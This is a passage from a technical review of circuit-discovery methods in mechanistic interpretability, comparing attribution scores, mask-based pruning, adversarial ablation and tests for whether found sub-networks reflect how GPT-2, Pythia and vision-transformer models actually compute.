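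Suppose a unit's activation rises by 0.9 in the first of two steps and by 0.1 in the second. The slope is 1 in the first step and 0 in the second, so the unit changes the output by 0.9. CEAP multiplies the rise by the slope in each step and adds the results, which gives 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise by the average slope, which gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. A second unit's activation rises by 0.5 in each step with a constant slope of 0.6, so it changes the output by 0.6, and both methods give it that score. EAP-IG therefore ranks the second unit above the first, even though the first changes the output more.

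Wu and colleagues prove that such reversals cannot happen with exact CEAP scores when the output is a sum of separate branches. Adding up slope times change along a branch gives the exact change in that branch's output, so the scores have the same order as the true effects. Real transformers are not simple sums of branches, so the guarantee does not fully apply to them.

In tests on two sizes of GPT-2 and two of Pythia, circuits found with CEAP from different samples overlapped at least as much as those found with EAP-IG. The two methods' circuits were about equally faithful, so CEAP's stability did not come from selecting edges irrelevant to the task.

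### Two sub-networks with few common edges

Chen and colleagues also searched for sub-networks that overlap as little as possible. They started from DiscoGP, which learns a mask over edges and zero-ablates the edges it removes. Its loss is lower when the sub-network does the task, is small, and leaves the rest of the model unable to do the task. After finding one sub-network, they ran the search again with a penalty for using any edge from the first.

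For indirect object identification, this gave one sub-network of 1,158 edges and another of 1,289. Both produced the right name every time, although they shared only 96 edges, a similarity of 4.1%. On eight other sets of prompts, similarity ranged from 5% to 11% and accuracy from 91% to 100%.

Two random selections of these sizes would share about 46 edges, a similarity of 1.9%. The measured similarity of 4.1% is about twice that, despite the penalty, though Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. They conclude that a model has no unique circuit for a task, and that several mechanisms for the task are active at the same time during normal operation.

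The first conclusion follows if a circuit is any small set of edges that does the task, but the second conclusion does not fit another of their results. Removing the first sub-network from the full model reduced accuracy to 46%, about what guessing would give, even though the remaining model contained 93% of the second sub-network's edges. If the second sub-network were an independent mechanism, the model should have kept most of its ability. Either the 96 edges the sub-networks share are essential to both, or the second sub-network works only when the search has removed the edges around it.

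An experiment by Chen and colleagues also provides evidence for a common core. They ran the search 20 times with the penalty, and 11 edges appeared in all 20 sub-networks. They regard this overlap as negligible because each sub-network had about 930 edges, but if the edges were random, practically none would be expected to appear in all 20. A sub-network of only those 11 edges gave the right name more than 90% of the time.

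The team then reduced the core to three edges: from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the value input of one attention head (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero), and from that head to the output. This three-edge sub-network was right 86.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues had identified the head as one that lowers the logit of the name it attends to, which in the full model is usually the right name. In the sub-network, the head has no query or key inputs, so it should spread its attention evenly over the prompt. The wrong name occurs twice in the prompt and the right name once, so the head would lower the wrong name's logit about twice as much as the right name's.

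If this explanation is correct, the sub-network finds the answer by counting names, using a head that normally works against the right answer. But Chen and colleagues found that removing any one of the three edges from the full model made almost no difference, while removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%. The explanation does not account for this drop, because losing a head that works against the right answer should not reduce accuracy.

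Chen and colleagues argue that even this core is unnecessary. When they excluded the three edges, they could not find a sub-network with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. They succeeded when they split the prompts by the order of the names and searched each half separately. But splitting the prompts makes the task easier. If the right name always comes first, a sub-network can succeed by choosing the first name, without detecting which name occurs twice. The result therefore does not show that the core is unnecessary for the full task.

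### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether differences between circuits reflect differences in computation by keeping the copying task fixed and changing only the words. They sorted words into four groups by how often each word occurs in Pythia's training text, and added a fifth condition that mixed all four groups. They ran ACDC three times in each condition, with new words each time. With five models, this gave 75 circuits.

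The models initially appeared to use partly different circuits for rare and common words. In every model, two circuits for the same group of words overlapped more than circuits for different groups did. The differences in similarity were small (0.013 to 0.032) but statistically reliable. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were also bigger. In the 1.4B model, circuits for the rarest group contained 3.2% of the edges, compared with 2.5% for the most common group.

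The researchers then tested each circuit on the other groups' words. They started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions, which had an accuracy of only 12% in the 1.4B model. Adding the edges found for one group raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that group's own words and by 73 on the other groups' words. Across the five models, the gain on the other groups' words was 81% to 97% of the gain on a group's own words.

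Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the added edges as specific to one group, but in every model the gain equals the gap between the core and the full circuit. They therefore seem to have added every circuit edge outside the core, including edges that several groups share. If so, they tested how well whole circuits transfer, which is still informative.

The average combines two directions that gave different results. In the 1.4B model, circuits for the two rarer groups scored about 83% on their own words, while circuits for the two more common groups scored 72% on those rarer words. Circuits for rarer words, however, did as well on common words as the circuits for common words did. The researchers attribute this to size, because the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain much of what the smaller ones use. Results from a second task, subject–verb agreement, support this explanation.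 In that task, the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the difference between the two directions was reversed in four of the five models.

In all models except the smallest, a looser core, made up of the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions, recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the strict core lacked. On the second task, such a core was about as accurate as the full circuits.

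The strict core contained most of the heads that earlier research had linked to copying. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what followed it. In the 1.4B model, all 25 heads that attended in this way from the end of the prompt to the target were in the core. Edges found in only one condition more often involved heads that spread their attention widely or attended to the start of the prompt.

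Only about 1% of those edges appeared in all three runs for their group, compared with 57% to 82% of the core edges. When the researchers ranked all edges by EAP-IG, the edges found in only one condition were mostly beyond the cutoff for a circuit of that size, while the core edges were well within it. ACDC thus selected the important edges more consistently than those near the borderline. Which borderline edges it keeps can depend on small differences between prompts, because removing one redundant edge makes another more important.

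Circuits from repeated runs on the same group were interchangeable. In the 1.4B model, only 21% to 27% of the edges in any run's circuit appeared in all three runs, but a circuit's accuracy on the words from another run was 99% to 102% of its accuracy on the words from its own run.

Another test used the full model instead of the circuits. When the researchers copied the residual stream at the last word from one prompt into another, the four larger models gave the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same group. This is limited evidence of a shared mechanism, because the copying worked best late in the model, at layer 21 of 24 in the 1.4B version. By then the stream may already contain the answer, which would transfer just as well even if different mechanisms had produced it.

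Circuits still had a small advantage on their own words, of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. Bayat Makou and colleagues consider this a side effect of replacing activations with those from altered prompts, since it disappeared with zero ablation. But zero ablation left the three largest models with almost no accuracy, so any advantage would have been hard to measure in them. With mean ablation, the 1.4B model's gain on other words was 66% of its gain on a circuit's own words, although the difference was not statistically significant. Weak specialisation therefore remains possible. The circuits also apply each edge at every position in the prompt, so they could not show whether two groups use the same edge at different positions.

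### A control with two mechanisms

A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test can detect differences that exist, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determined which rule applied. Under one rule, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and give an answer it had memorised for that token.

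Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of them, removing the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and removing the MLP blocks in the same layers did the reverse. The researchers therefore established, before running any circuit search, that these six models used different components for the two rules.

The search then gave very different results from those for rare and common words. Circuits for the same rule had a similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Same-rule circuits worked equally well on each other's prompts, but the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

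The control shows that the transfer test can distinguish some circuits. But the models had only four layers, and the two rules were unusually easy to separate because they depended on different types of component. A pretrained model might use two mechanisms that share most of their heads, and the control does not show that the test would distinguish them.

The control also shows why no fixed Jaccard similarity can separate circuits that share a mechanism from circuits that don't. Circuits for different rules had a similarity of 0.21, compared with a chance level of 0.14 from their difference in size alone. Pairs of copying circuits in the 1.4B model did nearly the same thing but had a similarity of only 0.37 to 0.39.

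### Testing selected edges or whole components

How well a circuit appears to work depends on which edges keep their normal values during the test. In an edge-level test, only the selected edges keep them. In a source-level test, if any of a component's outgoing edges was selected, all of its outgoing edges keep their normal values. For example, if a head sends its output to 100 later components and the search selected only one of these connections, a source-level test keeps the other 99 too.

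Bayat Makou and colleagues ran both tests on the core common to all five conditions. In the 1.4B model, accuracy was 12% when only the core's edges remained and about 97% when its components kept all their outgoing edges, a gap of 85 percentage points, compared with 22 points in the smallest model.

The 85-point gap is for the strict core, and source-level tests do not overstate every circuit by that much. ACDC's full circuits in the 1.4B model had an edge-level accuracy of 88%, so a source-level test could raise the figure by at most 12 points. The problem is greatest for incomplete circuits that touch many components, which can pass a source-level test because the test supplies the connections that the search missed.

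Source-level testing is reasonable when the claim is only that certain components are enough to produce the output, but it can't support a claim about how those components are connected. It also makes different circuits look more alike, since two circuits with different edges from the same heads can become the same sub-network once all of those heads' connections are restored.

### One mechanism or no unique circuit

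Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that many circuits can represent one mechanism. They distinguish three possible causes of variation: the search may be unstable, several minimal circuits may do the same thing, or the model may contain independent routes to the answer. Their results support the first two but do not settle the third. Testing the third would require removing several circuits, separately and together, and seeing whether the model can still do the task by another route.

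Chen and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect many different circuits. If each edge adds a fixed amount to the output, a circuit's output is the sum of those amounts. There are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 edges out of 40. If the sums all lie between −10 and 10, and we divide that range into 2,000 intervals of width 0.01, each interval contains about 69 million choices on average. Many different sets of edges must therefore give nearly the same output. These small differences in output do not change the circuit's answer as long as the right answer leads by a comfortable margin.

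The argument assumes that the effects of edges add up and that the model has no normalisation layers. Even when both assumptions hold, it shows only that many sets of edges produce similar outputs. Some of those sets may give the right answer through sums that never occur in the intact model, so a model that uses only one mechanism could still have many sufficient circuits.

Different circuits may reflect different computations. Wu and colleagues applied CEAP to individual prompts that tested subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The resulting circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template. They overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates, and that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible because a task has countless possible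 templates. Training models with sparse weights did not clearly solve the problem.

Borderline edges could more easily explain a gap of 0.02 between groups of words than a division this clear. But low overlap alone does not show that the computations differ. Testing each circuit on the other template, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did with rare and common words, would be more informative.

Transfer tests cover only the inputs that the researcher includes. In Drori's experiment, changing how common the names were would not have exposed the circuits that followed the wrong pronoun rule, because the two rules give different answers only when both names have the same gender. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running a search at least three times and keeping the edges that most runs select. This removes much of the random variation, but if most runs find the wrong rule, the edges they share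 will follow it too.

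## Tying a sub-network to the intact model

A search that checks only the output can return a sub-network that matches the model's output but computes it differently. Researchers have tried to prevent this by constraining the search and by starting it from contribution scores. They can also test the finished sub-network against the intact model.

### Learning the model's decisions instead of the labels

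Zhang changed the mask search of Gao and colleagues to compare circuits fairly between vision transformers. Each circuit explains one class, such as "American alligator". Zhang searches the model's 74,160 units for a small set that predicts "alligator" on the same images as the full model, and sets every other unit to its average activation.

Zhang trains the masks on the class that the model predicts for each image, even when it is wrong, instead of the correct label. Masks trained on other labels can produce a circuit for a rule that the model does not follow. In a control experiment, Zhang trained masks to answer with one class whenever the image showed another, unrelated class. The resulting circuits kept 19.0% of the units and reached 92.9% accuracy on images that the search had not used. When Zhang assigned the labels at random, so that there was no rule to learn, accuracy stayed near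 chance at 52.5%. So the masks could not memorise arbitrary labels, but they could easily use the model's ability to recognise one class to output another. Drori's nonsense circuit may have worked in a similar way.

In a model with 90% of its weights removed, circuits trained on labels recognised their class with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for the model itself. Training a circuit on the model's own decisions does not push it to be more accurate than the model.

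The sub-network can still reach those decisions by a rule the model does not use, as Drori's circuits did when they followed the second name. One yes-or-no decision per image also constrains the circuit only loosely. Two of Zhang's searches on the same images in the same order gave circuits with a Jaccard similarity of 0.65, far above the chance level of about 0.08. Many units still differed, so Zhang compares the sizes of circuits and not their individual units.

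### Limiting LayerNorm

A researcher can stop LayerNorm from amplifying the few units that remain by making the pruned model divide by the values LayerNorm used in the intact model. In Drori's experiments, this made the circuits much larger, and they generalised better in one model but worse in another. He still considers fixing the values right in principle.

Zhang found that exact values can also make the search unstable, because the averages that replace removed units sometimes make the residual stream much larger than normal. For example, if the intact model divides by 10 at some position and the averages raise the size of the stream there to 1,000, dividing by 10 leaves it 100 times too large. In Zhang's tests, such values caused numerical overflow, and nine class circuits lost all their units.

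The solution was a clamp. LayerNorm divides by

max(s, s₀),

where s is the value in the pruned model and s₀ the value in the intact model on the same image. If the stream has shrunk, s₀ is larger and prevents amplification. If the stream has grown, s is larger and brings it back to its usual size.

Clamping LayerNorm to the intact model's values affects models unequally. When Zhang did this, circuits trained on labels lost 22.6 percentage points of accuracy in the original model but 11.3 points in the model with 90% of its weights removed. The original model's circuits had relied more on amplification. Without the clamp, the pruned models' circuits had an apparent advantage of 0.2 to 2.3 percentage points of all units, and with 20 classes neither difference was statistically clear.

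A clamped circuit needs the full model to run on every image to supply s₀, so it cannot replace the model. This is a serious drawback for compression but not for explanation.

### Comparing circuits of equal fidelity

A circuit can always be smaller if it is allowed to match its model less well. Zhang therefore compares circuits only after bringing them to the same fidelity, measured by Cohen's κ:

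κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose a model predicts "alligator" for 10 of 100 images. A circuit that never predicts "alligator" agrees with the model on 90 images, but the agreement expected by chance is also 90%, so κ is 0. Correcting for chance matters for heavily pruned models, which often fail to predict the class at all.

For each class, Zhang takes the lowest κ of any model's circuit as the target. Zhang then ranks the units in each of the other circuits by their learned mask parameters and shrinks that circuit to the smallest size that still reaches the target. For the alligator class, the original model's circuit had a κ of 0.72 and the lowest κ was 0.68, so the original's circuit shrank from 16.7% to 15.8% of the units.

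When Zhang matched plain agreement instead of κ, the average circuit of one heavily pruned model fell from 15.9% of the units to 14.2%, which made it look simpler than the original model's. The order of the training images had a larger effect. The same model's circuits were 6.1 percentage points larger than the original's when the search processed all images of the class before any others, and 1.5 points larger when the images were shuffled.

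Matching makes the comparison fairer, but the sizes still depend on how the masks are trained. When Zhang retrained the original model's masks with twice the penalty on units, the new circuits reached the same κ with 7.3 percentage points fewer units than the trimmed ones. So saying that a class "uses 15% of the network" would describe Zhang's procedure as much as the model.

### Varying how much of the removed units remains

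All these searches judge a sub-network with every other unit fully replaced. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, set a stricter condition. A part of a network is unimportant on an input only if a researcher can remove any amount of it, together with any amount of the other unimportant parts, without changing the output. Each part is multiplied by

m = g + (1 − g) × r,

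where g is the importance of the part, from 0 to 1, and r can be any number from 0 to 1. A part with g = 1 always stays whole. A part with g = 0 may be absent, whole or anything in between.

The method splits each weight matrix into a sum of very simple matrices, each of which detects one pattern in its input and writes one pattern to its output. It uses these matrices as its parts, instead of neurons or heads. But the condition makes sense for any kind of unit, and it rules out the artificial pair a₁ and b₂ in the four-neuron network, where b₂ = ReLU(a₁ − 2a₂).

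Suppose a researcher keeps a₂ and b₁, the pair that carried the signal on the input 1. However much of a₁ remains, the sum entering b₂ is at most 1 − 2 = −1, so b₂ stays off and the output is always 1. If the researcher instead keeps a₁ and b₂, and a₂ is fully present while b₁ is absent, the sum entering b₂ is −1 and the output falls to 0. The artificial pair works only when a₂ is absent, so a researcher can use this condition to detect it without looking at activations.

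The condition does not require a sub-network to include redundant routes. For example, if either input of an OR gate is enough to turn it on, a sub-network that keeps only one of them gives the right output whatever happens to the other.

### Random and adversarial ablation

Nobody can try every combination of values for r, so the 2025 method draws them at random. On each training step, every unimportant part keeps a random fraction of its strength, and the output should still match the full model's.

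This makes it harder for removals to cancel. In the earlier pronoun example, units p and q shift the logit difference by +3 and −3, so removing both leaves it at +2 after a female name. If each unit instead keeps a random share of its strength, the difference is

2 + 3 × (share of p − share of q).

This is negative, and the answer is wrong, whenever q's share exceeds p's by more than 2/3, which happens in one in 18 draws. In a search that uses many draws, these errors favor keeping both units.

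Random draws are much less effective when the cancelling effects come from many small units. Suppose that 100 units add 0.03 each and 100 others subtract 0.03 each. The random shares largely average out, so the difference typically moves by only about 0.12 from its normal value of 2, and a random draw will practically never produce a wrong answer. But removing the 100 units that add and keeping the others whole still lowers the difference to −1.

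*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore added an adversary, which uses gradient ascent to search for the values of r that do the most damage. The method must find parts whose importance holds up under those values. The researchers applied it to a language model they had trained themselves, with four layers and 67 million parameters, and then looked for the parts responsible for single predictions. On "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The table shows the probability for two sub-networks under three treatments of the other parts.

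| Search | Parts kept | Others removed | Others at random strength | Others set by adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mask | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Four of the six parts carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and suggest that a pronoun will follow. An ordinary pruning study might have stopped at this explanation, but the adversary could destroy the prediction without changing any of the six parts. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six parts make "her" more likely but do not suppress the parts that would predict other words.

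A search with random ablation alone kept 14 parts, and the adversary reduced its probability to below 0.0005 too. This result is consistent with the example with 200 small units, but it does not prove that cancellation was the cause.

Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same fault in most earlier work with learned masks, including work on heads and neurons. They did not test those circuits, and a model's heads may offer fewer opportunities for cancellation than the roughly 10,000 small parts in their decomposition.

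### How strict the adversary should be

A strong enough adversary can break almost any description of a network. Parts that play no real role on an input still have tiny effects, and an adversary can change the output by combining thousands of them. To limit this when they measure robustness, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary choose one setting for a whole batch of texts, so that it cannot exploit the noise of a single text.

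The result depends on how long the adversary searches. The decomposed model's KL divergence from the original was 0.83 after 20 steps but 40.2 after 320, by which point the output no longer resembled the original. The sub-networks in the table had to withstand only four steps, so 150 parts is not a fixed size for the mechanism. A stronger adversary would probably have required more.

Bushnaq and colleagues have no firm rule for how robust a sub-network must be. They suggest identifying which removals a researcher might want to make, and on which inputs, and requiring the sub-network to withstand those.

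The stricter search also makes the result harder to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the two strongest routes among the 150 parts and did not try to explain the rest. An accurate description may need the extra parts, but a reader cannot yet understand how the model predicts one word from a list of 150 parts.

### Scores first, then masks

Contribution scores come from the intact network, so they might guide a mask search towards the units the network used. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) first runs edge attribution patching with a very low cutoff, which removes only the edges with the weakest scores. Edge Pruning then learns masks for the remaining edges, starting from values based on the scores.

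In a test on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, at about 94% sparsity, the combined method took 1,579 seconds, 46% less than the 2,921 seconds Edge Pruning took alone. The circuits were about equally good, with a KL divergence of 0.188 for the combined method and 0.190 for Edge Pruning. Attribution patching alone took only 4 seconds, but its circuit had a lower logit difference, 3.13 compared with 3.42 for the combined method.

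The combined method also kept four heads that reduce attention to the repeated name. Attribution patching dropped some of them at high sparsity because each scored low individually. The lower cutoff kept them through the first step, so the mask search could then detect their combined effect. Gu and colleagues tested only this one task and model, and did not tune the cutoff.

Edges that this kind of filter removes by mistake cannot be recovered later. If a query's score is near zero because it lies in a flat region of softmax, the first step may remove its edges, and the mask search will not include them. A lower cutoff reduces this risk but also saves less time.

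Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, avoid the problem by using scores only as starting values for pruning. They rank the edges in each layer by their EAP-IG scores and turn each rank into a probability of keeping the edge. Edge Pruning then adjusts these probabilities for 1,000 steps, so a low starting probability can still rise. The masks show how important an edge is but not whether it helps or harms the task, so they take the sign of its effect from the EAP-IG score or from a gradient through the masked model.

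This was their entry to the 2025 competition on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They also tried averaging the scores of several methods. The table gives averages over three model-task combinations on the private test data.

| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Average of three gradient methods | 1.59 | 0.04 |
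| Average of all four methods | 1.83 | 0.03 |

CPR improved, but CMD, the distance from the model, did not. CPR was already above 1, so the rise to 1.83 means that the circuits favoured the right answer even more strongly than before. Mondorf and colleagues had chosen the settings for Edge Pruning by minimising CMD minus CPR, which rewards a higher CPR even when it is already above 1. The circuits did perform better on the task, but there is no sign that they came closer to the model.

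Starting from scores also doesn't guarantee that the search ends near the intact network. In the work on image classifiers, gates that started at 1 kept the search close to the network's normal activations. Mondorf and colleagues instead started with 90% or 95% of the edges removed on average, so many activations had probably changed before the first step. The search then uses the same loss as ordinary Edge Pruning, which any sub-network with the right output can still satisfy. The scores can make the search more likely to find the route the model used, but only the loss determines what the search may keep.

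### Better selection from the same scores

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they used them to choose edges. They recalculated the scores on ten random resamples of the training data. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, 9.1% of the edges with non-negligible scores helped the task in some samples and harmed it in others. The team could then drop edges whose scores did not reliably keep the same sign.

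They also replaced the greedy search with integer programming, which finds the set of at most k edges with the highest total score. Every component in the set must have at least one edge in and one edge out, so that none is cut off from the input or the output. For CMD, they also required a minimum share of edges with positive scores.

Integer programming with this minimum share improved CMD in four of six combinations of model and task, and integer programming with the resampled scores improved CPR in four of six. Most changes were small. On GPT-2 small, for example, CMD fell from 0.0308 to 0.0294. Dropping unstable edges sometimes made results worse. For indirect object identification on the validation data, it lowered CMD from 0.056 to 0.035 in Gemma-2 but raised it from 0.025 to 0.285 in Qwen-2.5.

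In early experiments, integer programming found circuits with much higher total scores than the greedy search did, but the circuits were hardly better. Nikankin and colleagues suspect that the scores differ too much from the edges' true importance. Another possible reason is that adding up the scores ignores how the edges work together, which would be a problem even if each score were exact.

### Random sub-networks of equal size

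Once a search has finished, the easiest test is to compare the sub-network it found with random sub-networks of the same size. This can refute the claim that the selected units are special. If a network is so robust that any 15% of its units can do the task, a good result for one particular 15% doesn't support that claim.

Zhang compared the selected circuits with randomly drawn ones that had the same number of units at each location in the network, such as the attention outputs of a given layer. The selected circuits made the same decision as the full model on 89.4% to 90.2% of the images, while the random circuits did so on at most 67.9%.

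But almost any successful search will pass this test, including one that finds an artificial pathway, because the search has compared a huge number of sub-networks, unlike the random draw. A harder control is to repeat the whole search on a rule the model does not follow, as Zhang did with the unrelated classes and Drori with the nonsense task. If the search succeeds there too, its success on the real task is weak evidence about the model.

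### Inputs that the search did not use

Testing on held-out inputs can reveal that a sub-network fits only the examples used in the search, but it can't reveal a wrong rule that also gives the right answers on the new inputs. Zhang's circuits for the unrelated classes reached their 92.9% on held-out images. The six parts that predict "her" after "The princess lost" also predict it after "The lady lost", again with a probability of 0.895, although they leave out most of what the model does.

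A more useful test applies the sub-network to an input for which two explanations predict different outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues also found six parts that predict "his" after "The prince lost". These parts might detect that a prince is male, or the model might use "his" unless something indicates a woman. When the team ran the six parts on the sentence about the princess, the parts again predicted "his". This counts against the first explanation, because nothing in that sentence is male. Several of the parts also respond in female contexts, though less often, which is consistent with this result.

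As with Drori's two pronoun rules, this kind of test depends on the researcher thinking of the other explanation.

### Activations before and after pruning

A researcher can also run the same input through the intact model and the sub-network and compare the activation of each unit that both contain. This can show that a label based on a unit's behavior in the sub-network is wrong for the intact model. For example, one of Drori's units separated questions from statements only after pruning.

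The comparison takes only one run of each network per input. It also reveals faults that a count of dead neurons does not, as in the variant of the four-neuron network where b₂ was never dead but became ten times as active.

Some differences are harmless, however. In one of Drori's circuits, a unit still distinguished male names from female ones after its activations had shifted. Checking whether a unit still distinguishes the same inputs is therefore more informative than checking whether its values are identical. Comparing activations also gives no information about units outside the sub-network. A circuit that keeps one of two redundant routes may reproduce every activation on that route and still omit half of what produced the output.

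### Necessity in the intact model

Removing the selected units from the otherwise intact model can refute the claim that the model depends on them. Removing them from the sub-network instead can give a different result, as another example from Bushnaq and colleagues shows. Their model closes an angle bracket after "u , v" with a probability of 0.547, and the adversarial search kept 158 parts for this prediction. Some of these parts write the output of the first of the model's three later attention layers. When the team removed them from the intact model at the last position, the probability fell to 0.015. Removing them from the sub-network, with everything outside it switched off, left the probability at about 1, so a necessity test there would have suggested that these parts do nothing.

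Passing the test does not show what a unit does. In the model's last attention layer, removing all but one of the selected output parts lowered the probability only to 0.498. Removing the last one too nearly destroyed the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues think that this part mainly keeps activations at their usual size. It probably carries no information about brackets.

Failing the test is not conclusive either, because backup heads can hide a contribution, as they do for the name mover heads in GPT-2 small. A researcher would also have to remove the backup heads to refute the name movers' role.

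### Restoring pruned weights

Zhang's test repairs a damaged model instead of damaging an intact one. Zhang removed 70% of a vision transformer's weights in one step, without retraining, and measured how far the log-probability of the right class fell for each of 100 classes. Then, for one class at a time, Zhang restored pruned weights that connect units in that class's circuit, leaving the rest of the network pruned. The circuit came from the original model.

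Restoring the weights in a class's own circuit undid 93% of the total damage from pruning with Wanda, a method that ranks weights by their size and the strength of their inputs, and 81% of the damage from pruning by size alone. The restored weights made up about 4% of the weights in the model's main layers. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random sets of units undid at most 42%. For alligators, accuracy had dropped from 92% to 48%, and restoring the class's own circuit brought it back to 92%.

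The circuit might have had an advantage if its weights came from more important layers or had higher pruning scores. Zhang therefore also compared equal numbers of circuit weights and other weights from each layer and range of scores. With Wanda, the circuit's weights undid 94% of the damage and the others undid 8%.

A rise in log-probability can also be misleading. When Zhang chose weights by their gradients in the pruned model, the repaired model predicted the class being repaired for most images of other classes. Zhang counted a repair only if such errors rose by no more than one percentage point, and the class circuits met this condition.

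The test can refute the claim that a circuit contains the connections a class depends on. It is more independent of the search than the other tests, because the damage came from a pruning method that did not use the circuit, and because all units keep running instead of being replaced by averages. But it shows where the important connections are, not what they compute. If a circuit contains the right head but the description of how that head works is wrong, restoring the head's weights will still repair the model. Zhang's circuits for unrelated classes would make a good control. If restoring their weights repaired the model equally well, the test could not distinguish a circuit that follows the model's rule from one that does not.
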